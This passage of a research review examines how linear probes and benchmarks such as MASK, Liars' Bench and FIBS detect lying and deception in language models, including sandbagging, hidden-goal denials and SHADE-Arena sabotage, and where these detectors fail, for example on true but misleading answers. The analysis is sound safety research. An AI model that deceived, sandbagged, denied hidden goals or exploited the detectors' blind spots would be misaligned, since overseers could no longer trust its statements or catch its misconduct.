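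The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 in the trained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.50–0.58 in a copy with random weights. They therefore depend almost entirely on what the model has learned, unlike the probes for Python syntax.

Poulis and colleagues also made the sentences harder to evaluate. Probes trained on simple city sentences transferred to negated sentences and to two facts joined by "and", but they transferred poorly to claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Longer lists also make the sentences longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the poor transfer.

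When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual sentences, the resulting directions were almost perpendicular to those from the sentences alone. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the main difference was whether the prompt asked for an evaluation.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on different kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes transferred well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They mostly failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model gave up its own earlier answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonest statements, and the paper counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. The near-chance score on this second kind doesn't fit a probe for plain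 factual truth either, since such a probe would have scored close to 0.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. But a joint probe may combine several concepts. If two kinds of falsehood shift activations along perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, then $d_1 + d_2$ can detect both. Ying and colleagues suggest this may be why the general direction failed to steer. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions slightly strengthened it.

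Their results are also a warning about cosine similarity. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A weighted version explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the test activations vary. Axes along which they hardly vary barely affect the ranking of texts, so the weighted cosine gives them little weight. Two truth directions can therefore differ by ordinary cosine but rank the same texts in nearly the same order.

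As of late 2026, the evidence supports a shared truth direction for simple factual statements, especially in the later layers of capable models, but doesn't justify assuming that this direction also covers counting, multi-step arithmetic or every kind of lie.

### Four meanings of a "false" label

A researcher who labels a text "false" might mean that the sentence is false, that the model represents it as false, that the model asserts something it represents as false, or that the model is trying to create a false belief. The same text can meet some of these definitions and not others.

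| Case | Sentence is false | Model represents it as false | Model asserts what it represents as false | Model tries to create a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wrongly believes the car has had no accidents, and says so | yes | no | no | no |
| It reads a false advertisement for the car | yes | yes | no | no |
| It knows of an accident and denies it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It invents an accident to put off a buyer, but there really was one | no | yes | yes | yes |
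| It knows of an accident and answers that the car passed its last inspection, which is true | no | no | no | yes |

The 2023 collections label only the first property. The model reads their sentences and doesn't assert them, even though Azaria and Mitchell's title refers to lying.

Showing that an accurate probe detects what a model believes requires evidence about the model. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Role-play adds another complication. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the probes failed.

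A model can produce a false statement without lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that the model may be mistaken, or that training may have conditioned it to produce the statement regardless of its beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that even detectors aimed at lies had trouble with specially trained models when researchers checked the models' beliefs separately.

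### Deceiving with true statements

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) is about the last case in the table. Its example is the American perjury case Bronston v. United States, in which an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich for about six months. The reply was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception in language models, calls this pragmatic distortion and separates it from fabrication and from leaving out relevant facts.

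Berger first tested whether small open models can choose such answers. The test had 97 questions based on Azaria and Mitchell's collection, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. Berger prompted each model either to lie or to deceive without lying, with either no examples or two. The table shows how many times out of 97 each model chose the requested kind of answer, compared with about 32 expected from guessing.

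| Model | Mislead, no examples | Mislead, two examples | Lie, no examples | Lie, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 67 | 65 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 22 | 30 | 57 |

Gemma and Llama could pick out misleading truths when given examples, but Mistral could not. As Berger acknowledges, the models were told to choose from a list, so the result shows that they can recognise such answers but not that they would invent them for their own ends.

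For the second experiment, Berger trained truth probes on 6,217 other sentences. One version of the probe read each sentence alone, and the other read it as the answer to a question in a short dialogue. Berger then fed all three kinds of answer to the models in the matching format and counted how many the probes classified as false:

| Model | Format | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
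|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | sentence alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | sentence alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | sentence alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

With sentences alone, the probes flagged significantly more lies than misleading answers in all three models, but with dialogues the difference was significant only in Gemma. The Mistral figures are less reliable because the Mistral probes were only 61–66% accurate on ordinary true and false sentences, compared with about 90% for Llama.

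Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have learned to detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood. They may instead have learned to detect whether a reply answers the question. In one item, the question is what a hippopotamus eats, and the misleading option is a remark about the prey of most African predators. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones could flag that remark just because it isn't the right answer. Testing this would require true but irrelevant replies that mislead nobody, and Berger's test had none.

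Berger also supplied the answers that the probes were run on, and left out the instruction to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that truth probes often fail to flag misleading sentences, but it doesn't test what they would detect while a model is trying to mislead someone. The basic objection holds either way, because even a perfect detector of statements that a model represents as false would have nothing to detect in Bronston's answer.

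### Probing for what the listener believes

Berger proposes training probes on second-order beliefs, meaning what the model represents another person as believing. A monitor could compare these beliefs with what the model represents as true, and flag replies that the model represents as leading the listener to a false belief. Bronston, for example, expects the examiner to conclude that he never had a personal account, and knows that this is wrong. Berger cites earlier work showing that language models represent other agents' beliefs, but doesn't build or test the proposed probe.

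The proposal targets the right part of the problem, since every definition of deception that Berger considers involves a false belief in someone else. Berger says it promises to cover all instances of deception and nothing else. That is too optimistic, because a tutor who corrects a pupil also represents the pupil as holding a false belief, so a mismatch between the two beliefs is not enough to show deception. The monitor would have to detect that the reply is meant to create or preserve the false belief. The monitor could also miss a model that has learned misleading phrases because they earn rewards, without representing their effect on the listener. One of the definitions Berger cites would still count that model's behaviour as deception if the false beliefs serve the system's goals.

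A list of true and false sentences doesn't record what anyone believes, so such a probe would also need dialogues labelled with what the listener believes before and after each reply, and with what the model predicted the listener would conclude. The examples would have to include honest corrections and harmless changes of subject, or the probe could learn to flag any reply to a mistaken listener.

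## Deception defined by instructions to lie

Researchers who want examples of deception, not just false sentences, often tell the model to deceive. They then label its responses according to the instruction, so they don't have to establish what the model believes or is trying to achieve.

### One statement after two instructions

Zou and colleagues introduced the basic design in *Representation Engineering* (2023), with one instruction to be honest and another to be untruthful. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues turned it into a deception detector in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Their method has four steps:

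1. Insert a factual statement into a conversation as if the model had written it, after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world."
2. Insert the same statement after a matching instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person.
3. Record the activations at every token of the statement except the last five.
4. Train a logistic-regression probe to predict which instruction the model received.

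*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that dropping the last five tokens of a statement makes the probe rely on how the instruction changed the activations. For example, "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" is cut to "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false.

The same statement follows both instructions, so its truth alone can't predict the label. But a complete true sentence is consistent with the instruction to be honest and violates the instruction to lie, so a probe could learn to recognise disobedience. Cutting the sentence short makes disobedience harder to recognise.

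### Being told to lie and lying

Even the "deceptive" training examples contain no deception, because the model doesn't write the statements and the original study used true ones. These examples share an instruction to be deceptive. The instruction might lead the model to represent an intention to mislead, as Natarajan and colleagues believe, or to prepare to play a character. Or the activations might only reflect that the word "deceptive" occurred earlier in the text.

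The model may well be role-playing, since the instruction begins with "Pretend". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares a role-playing model to an actor, who knowingly says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. A probe that learned to detect role-play might miss a model that is really trying to fool its user.

Some researchers let the model write its own answers under each instruction. "Told to lie" and "lied" are then separate labels, and Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often they agree. If half the answers follow each instruction, the rate of agreement is:

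$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the shares of answers that are lies under the two instructions. Jayabahu measured them in a game where a rival asks the model for a secret number, either 0 or 1. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of its answers under the honest instruction and in 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed in (0.882 + 0.688) / 2 = 78.5% of cases. With one pair of instructions, Gemma 2 9B obeyed every time. The two labels were then identical, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect either lies or instructions to lie.

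As a control, Jayabahu inserted replies that didn't mention the secret number, so none of them could be false. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new rounds of the game and new wordings. Another experiment used only the deceptive instruction and tested whether a probe could separate the model's lies from its truthful answers. The AUROC was 0.607 for one wording of the instruction and 0.080 for another, and neither result is good enough for a lie detector. The other three wordings produced too few lies or too few truthful answers to test.

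### The 2025 results and later tests

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used two training sets with Llama 3.3 70B. One contained the instruction pairs, and the other contained simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They tested the probes on more elaborate cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The probes transferred impressively from statements about whales to cases where nobody told the model to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) directly compares such cases with instructed deception.

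The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. Cooney could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. A reply's score is the average of its token scores, but the code set the threshold using the individual token scores from all chat replies pooled. When Cooney set the threshold using reply scores, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies. Pooling gives long replies more weight, so short replies with high scores may have had little influence on the threshold, although each counts as a false alarm. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

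Even if the 1% figure is correct, it applies only to chat unrelated to deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probe responds partly to whether a scenario is about deception, not only to whether the reply is deceptive. It could therefore flag an honest answer to a question about fraud. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained with the same pair of instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

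von Klinski and colleagues retested both training sets on Llama 3.3 70B with their role-play questions. Each question has a true answer from the default assistant and a false one from a character. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In the next, both answers followed the character's prompt. A separate test asked for sums in a particular format, such as square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". The table shows the AUROC for ranking false answers as more deceptive than true ones.

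| Training set | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer breaks the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |

A probe that detected only what the prompt asked for would score 0.5 in the middle column, because the prompt is the same for both answers. The instruction-pair probe scored close to 0.5, while the role-play probe kept most of its accuracy. The two training sets for "deception" therefore produced probes that performed similarly in the first test but very differently in the next.

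Instruction pairs don't always fail this test. Von Klinski's team also tested the original version by Zou and colleagues, which scored 0.824 when both answers followed the character's prompt. That version used nearly the same examples, but with "untruthful" instead of "dishonest" in the instruction, and took the first principal component instead of fitting a logistic regression.

In the format test, both probes usually rated the correct answer as more deceptive, which suggests that they treat disobedience as a sign of deception. True statements after an instruction to deceive could teach a probe this association, even with their endings removed. But probes trained on plain true and false sentences also failed the test, so instruction pairs can't be the only cause. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a false statement normally breaks a rule, because developers train models to be honest.

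### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the wording of the instructions matters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of instructions. Thirty-four pairs expressed the general contrast in different ways, for example as a role, a short command or a command repeated several times. Another sixteen each targeted one kind of deception, such as white lies, exaggeration, concealment or hoaxes, taken from a taxonomy in *In the Mind's Eye*, a 1991 book edited by Druckman and Bjork. The concealment pair contrasts being open about the basis of a claim with hiding it. The last seven pairs were controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, role-play and ignorance.

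The team trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. They computed each probe's AUROC on 150 replies from three deception tests, then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each of these four choices. They later repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
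|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

All the probes scored the same replies, so, as Jayabahu points out, the 70.6% describes differences between the fitted probes. It comes from the researcher's choice of examples, and doesn't mean that the model represented deception differently from one test to another.

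The analysis shows that wording mattered a great deal among the pairs the team tried, but not how much wording matters relative to facts in general, because each choice's share of the variance depends on how widely that choice varied. The pairs varied a lot, and the paper doesn't say that the analysis excluded the seven controls, which should be poor at detecting deception. As an invented example, if 50 deception pairs had an average AUROC of 0.70 and seven control pairs averaged 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group, the gap between the groups would account for 63% of the variance among pairs.

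The team varied the layers much less, trying layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all in the middle or later part of the model. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared layers further apart in a different model. On a test in which the model gives wrong answers to hazardous questions, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 two thirds of the way through.

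The small share for the training facts is partly a result of the design. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part that depends on the instruction, $P$, a part that depends on the fact, $F$, and an interaction $I$ between the two. The difference in means over $n$ facts is then:

$$v = P_{\text{dec}} - P_{\text{hon}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I_{\text{dec},i} - I_{\text{hon},i}\right)$$

The $F$ terms cancel because every fact appears once after each instruction, so a different set of facts can change the direction only through the interaction. Natarajan and colleagues used logistic regression, for which the cancellation isn't exact, but because the pairs are matched, its direction should also depend little on the topic.

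The team concludes that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statement. There is good evidence that they don't detect content, but the variance shares don't show that they detect intention, because the facts would cancel in the same way if the probes detected role-play or the word "deceptive". Better evidence comes from comparing the scores that different probes gave to the same replies. The seven control probes, including the one for role-play, clustered separately. The deception probes therefore detect something other than what the role-play control detects, though they could still be detecting the topic of deception.

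### The best pair for each test

Natarajan and colleagues then evaluated the probes on ten sets of replies written by Gemma. Five came from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. With the default instruction pair, the mean AUROC was 0.689. The best single pair raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best of the sixteen kinds of deception separately for each test raised it to 0.797. These are the figures for five of the tests:

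| Test | Default pair | Best pair for that test |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about well-known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The highest mean comes from running all sixteen probes on each test and choosing the best one after seeing the results, which favours lucky scores. On the smallest test, which has 54 replies, the best of sixteen probes would typically score above 0.8 even if each had a true AUROC of 0.7 and their errors were independent. Real probes make similar mistakes, so the actual advantage is smaller. The team calls the figure a ceiling, but the conference's lay summary of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* presents a 20% improvement without mentioning that the probes were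 chosen after seeing the results. That percentage is the average of the relative gains on the ten tests, while the mean AUROC rose by 16%.

Luck doesn't explain the whole gain. When the researchers split each test in half, the probe that scored highest on one half also scored highest on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled replies from the situation of interest, and anyone who has those can train a probe on them directly. Probes trained on part of each test reached at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten tests, although some of that accuracy may come from quirks of the test.

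The gap between 0.721 and 0.797 also exaggerates the benefit of using several probes. The team chose the best single pair from the general wordings, not the sixteen kinds of deception, and based the choice on three tests, none of them from MASK. For a fair comparison, the single pair should also be the one that did best across all ten tests.

On the well-known facts, the default pair tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.626, so most of the improvement to 0.697 comes from correcting the inverted ranking. But a user without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse the scores.

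One example suggests why the ranking was inverted. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about faults in the 737 MAX's software before the crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe classifies telling the truth as deceptive when the role requires a lie. This fits the format test, in which a correct answer also broke an instruction.

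### Matched probes or one broad detector

Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe for that kind. This helps only if they can choose the right probe in advance from the name of the threat alone. To test this, the team prompted the model to produce honest and deceptive replies for each of the 16 kinds, using new wording. The matching probe beat the default one for 12 kinds and ranked among the top three for 8, whereas a random ranking would put it there for 3 on average.

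This partly supports matching, but instructions defined the kinds of deception in both the training data and these tests, so a probe trained on one instruction to conceal something may simply recognise another such instruction. Many probes did well on several of the test sets, including those for evasion, hoaxes and forgery. The team acknowledges that all the probes probably detect partly the same thing.

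The names also describe the probes only loosely. The instruction for "counterfeit" tells the model to make up sources or evidence, and the one for "forgery" tells it to fabricate details or evidence. Despite their similar names and instructions, the two probes behaved differently. The counterfeit probe's scores matched no other probe's closely, while the forgery probe belonged to a tight cluster with evasion and white lies. The difference may come from the honest instructions, since one asks the model to cite only real sources and the other asks it to admit when it can't verify a claim. The study used only one pair of instructions for each kind of deception, so it's unclear whether differences between probes come from the kind of deception or the wording. Using several pairs for each kind would make it possible to separate the two.

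The strongest practical reason for a broad detector is that a model may deceive in ways its developers don't expect. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes, but this adds false alarms. If sixteen probes each flag 1% of honest replies independently, together they flag about 15%. To bring the total down to 1%, each probe would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more deception.

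Cooney tried to broaden a single probe by using the more varied training sets from Natarajan's study, but this didn't help. Across a range of models, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies classified correctly) fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

Von Klinski and colleagues had more success with a probe trained on true and false statements, along with questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. The added questions broke the correlation between obeying the prompt and telling the truth. They didn't divide deception into kinds, and the probe's AUROC was 0.980 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.976 when both followed the character's prompt. Some of the failures that look like evidence for many kinds of deception may therefore come from a flaw in the training examples. But this probe targets false statements, so it isn't designed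 to catch statements that are true but misleading, and the researchers chose the extra examples with their own tests in mind.

A broad detector also needs something inside the model that different kinds of deception share. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* leaves open whether this exists, and predicts that simple, reflex-like forms of deception will have separate mechanisms. Moustafa and colleagues' uneven results are consistent with that view. Two thirds of the way through the model, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 for the model's lies about whether it was a human or an AI, but only 0.13 for its denials of having hazardous knowledge.

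A broad detector may still be possible despite these failures, because every probe in Natarajan's comparison learned from a single pair of instructions. The 0.721 is the result for the pair the team selected, not the limit for a single detector. For now, a matched probe is a sensible addition for an organisation that has a specific worry and labelled examples to check the probe on. Without such examples, a probe's name is weak evidence of what it will detect.

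## Deception defined by what the model knew and said

A label based on an instruction records what the researcher asked for, but the model may have done something else. A behavioural definition bases the label on the model's replies instead. The researcher gives the model a reason to deceive, such as a manager who wants bad news kept quiet, without telling it to deceive, and collects its replies. The researcher then finds out what the model believes about the subject and labels a reply as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

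The replies are on-policy, and researchers don't have to assume that the model followed its instructions. But they can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so every study needs a rule for deciding what the model believed, and that rule becomes part of the study's definition of deception.

### Asking with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for about 1,500 examples. Each concerns one proposition with a definite answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

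1. The model answers a pressure prompt, which a person wrote to make a false answer attractive.
2. It answers the same question three times in neutral wording. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two questions about related details.
3. A judge model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, or records that the reply gives no clear value.
4. A program compares the value given under pressure with the one given in the neutral answers. If they differ, the reply counts as a lie.

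Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do cases where the neutral answers disagree with each other.

The label doesn't depend on the true poverty rate, 11.4%. By this rule, a model that believes the rate was 9% is honest if it says 9% and lies if it says 11.4% under pressure. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

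Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants someone to accept as true, but their procedure doesn't check for this intention. They chose situations where a false reply could plausibly mislead somebody, such as press statements and grant proposals. Some of the prompts also come close to an instruction to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of prompt, which include requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and requests for misinformation. In another type, the system prompt gives the model the facts privately and encourages a false story. MASK asks no belief questions for this type because the model has just read the facts. It therefore assumes belief in these examples and uses questions to establish it in the others, but applies the same label to lies in both.

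The team labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. They also asked GPT-4o to step out of its assigned role and say whether its earlier replies had been true. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, although a model can stay in its role and keep lying.

### Where the labels go wrong

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, also labels replies by comparing them with the model's answers in neutral conditions. EleutherAI, a research group which in July 2026 entered a lie-detection contest that used this definition, points out that the definition ignores intent. One reply labelled a lie would mislead nobody, because the model says that Ankara is in Turkey and announces that it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise before saying that Ankara is in Luxembourg.

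Chance can also produce apparent lies. Suppose a model is unsure about a question and says "yes" 70% of the time, with or without pressure. If the researcher asks once in each condition, the two answers will differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. If the researcher first requires three matching neutral answers, 12% of such questions will produce an apparent lie. With ten, less than 1% will.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had this problem with sycophancy. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and at first labelled many of them by whether the model's answer changed under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the examples with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. Sycophancy labels changed the most, because many of the switches towards the user's opinion were probably random.

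Hopkins and colleagues describe a lie as a false statement that the model knows is false, but their instructions to GPT-5, the reviewing model, also list omissions, evasions and true but misleading statements. Some labels may therefore have changed because the definition became broader. On about ten examples of each kind, GPT-5's agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% for games to 100% for sycophancy.

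A prompt can also change what the model believes. Ren and colleagues avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests" for this reason, but a role may have the same effect. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may hold different beliefs while playing a company's spokesperson. Its answers to neutral prompts would then be the wrong standard for judging whether its replies in the role are deceptive, and a detector trained on those labels could learn to recognise the role rather than deception.

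Cooney checked the part of Liars' Bench in which models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. If a model answers correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the question sounds dangerous, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie. An automated reviewer disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" labels for Llama 3.3 70B. If all the disputed labels were wrong, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. The limit is probably higher, because many of the disputes seem to come from errors in the answer key, and a model that believes a wrong answer in the key but gives a different one is still lying by this definition.

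### Deception with and without an instruction

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* had already found that probes trained on instructed deception worked on uninstructed cases. Luikham's *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* tested transfer in both directions, using Llama 3.1 70B.

Every prompt gave the model a fact and then asked about it. In the instructed set, the system prompt told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous set, it gave the model a reason to deceive. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a worker has been injured, and reporting the injury would lead to heavy fines. Instructed replies were labelled according to the instruction, while a judge model labelled the spontaneous replies by their content.

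At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, averaged over the tokens of the reply. The model's activations have 8,192 entries, so the cosine between two random directions would typically be about 0.011 in size. The instructed and spontaneous directions share a substantial component, but each also contains much that the other doesn't.

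The table shows how well probes separated honest from deceptive replies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 |

Transfer looks better from spontaneous to instructed deception, but the instructed test is also easier. The spontaneous probe reached 98.0% of the best probe's accuracy on the instructed test, while the instructed probe reached 95.6% of the best probe's accuracy on the spontaneous test. The 0.893 is also the best result Luikham found for this direction of transfer, and it comes from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the tokens of the reply. In one run at layers 20 and 25, the same kind of probe did no better than guessing.

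The difference was much larger when probes had to classify the type of deception. Spontaneous probes correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Instructed probes correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The instructions named the type of deception, so the instructed probes may have learned to detect which word was in the prompt.

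The instructed directions usually worked better for steering. The table shows the judge's average deception scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after adding each direction.

| Prompts | Type | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Reason to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction to be honest | Fabrication | below 1 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
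| Instruction to be honest | Omission | about 1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The exception is omission on spontaneous prompts, where the spontaneous direction was also slightly better at suppressing deception. For fabrication, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the spontaneously deceptive replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. The first two percentages match 28 and 25 replies out of 29, a difference of only three replies.

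The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where detection was poor. A spontaneous probe trained and tested there had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530. The instructed and spontaneous directions at that token were almost perpendicular at layer 35, with cosines of 0.052 and 0.008, yet both kinds changed how often the model deceived, a shared effect that could not have been predicted from the cosines alone.

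Luikham offers two explanations for the asymmetry in detection. Spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that detects them also works on obvious cases, or the judge's noisier labels may have kept the probes from relying on features of one setting. The study can't separate these explanations because the situation and the source of the labels changed together. Having the judge label the instructed replies too would keep the source of the labels constant, but the honest and deceptive examples in the instructed set would still have different prompts, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction.

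### FIBS: a narrower label and many more examples

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set aside the question of intent. They trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as replies containing a statement that the model believes is false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a tool.
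- The model gives a different answer when the researcher removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible.
- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

The training dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families and relies mainly on facts established in the conversation and on well-known facts. The labels are therefore the same for any competent model, so the team could reuse the data without questioning each model about its beliefs. About 76% of the transcripts are existing examples with an added follow-up question, 18% come from families in which various models wrote their own replies, and 6% cover special cases such as assistants that misreport a tool's output.

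The follow-up questions help to separate the falsehood from other properties of the text. Suppose the question is "Did you answer accurately?"

| First answer | Reply to the follow-up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| true | Yes | honest |
| true | No | falsehood |
| false | Yes | falsehood |
| false | No | honest |

If all four cases are equally common, a probe that detects only a false first answer will be right half the time, and so will a probe that detects only the word "No". To do better, a probe has to use the relation between whether the first answer is false and whether the model says "No".

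The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a review by Claude Fable 5. The reviewer used a similar definition, so the estimate measures how consistently the labels follow that definition but doesn't establish that each probed model held the belief in question.

The probes read activations from six layers. The simplest were averages of linear probes, while the largest was a small neural network that read many tokens and all six layers together. To score a transcript, the researchers usually added a follow-up question, filled in the answer "Yes" and then "No", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The wording of the question is therefore part of the definition of deception. Changing the question moved the AUROC on a sabotage test by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5 2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

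In that test, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does a task for a user while also pursuing a hidden side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 for detecting steps taken after the sabotage began, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text. At a 1% false alarm rate on Qwen3.5 397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than the text monitor, depending on the test. The agents wrote their own replies, but the system prompt told them to pursue the side task, so these results don't show how well the probes detect spontaneous sabotage.

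### When the transcript can't reveal the lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases where the label depends on the model's beliefs. They kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten neutral attempts, then added a hint pointing to another answer. For each question, they collected replies that followed the hint and replies that didn't. A follow-up question asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. A model may sincerely treat a hint as evidence and change its mind, which is a difficulty for MASK's method. The follow-up avoids this difficulty because the model would still be wrong to claim that the hint made no difference. The largest probe scored close to the maximum on Qwen3.5 models from 9B upwards, but so did a measure based on the model's own probabilities for the two answers to the follow-up.

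A second test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The test used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes it easier than monitoring ordinary conversations. The judge also rated the answers against the facts, so treating a false answer as deceptive means assuming that the model knew it was false.

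The third test used eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes had to distinguish these denials from denials of goals the model didn't have. "Self-report" is the measure based on the model's own answer probabilities.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
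| Protects animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters researchers at Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
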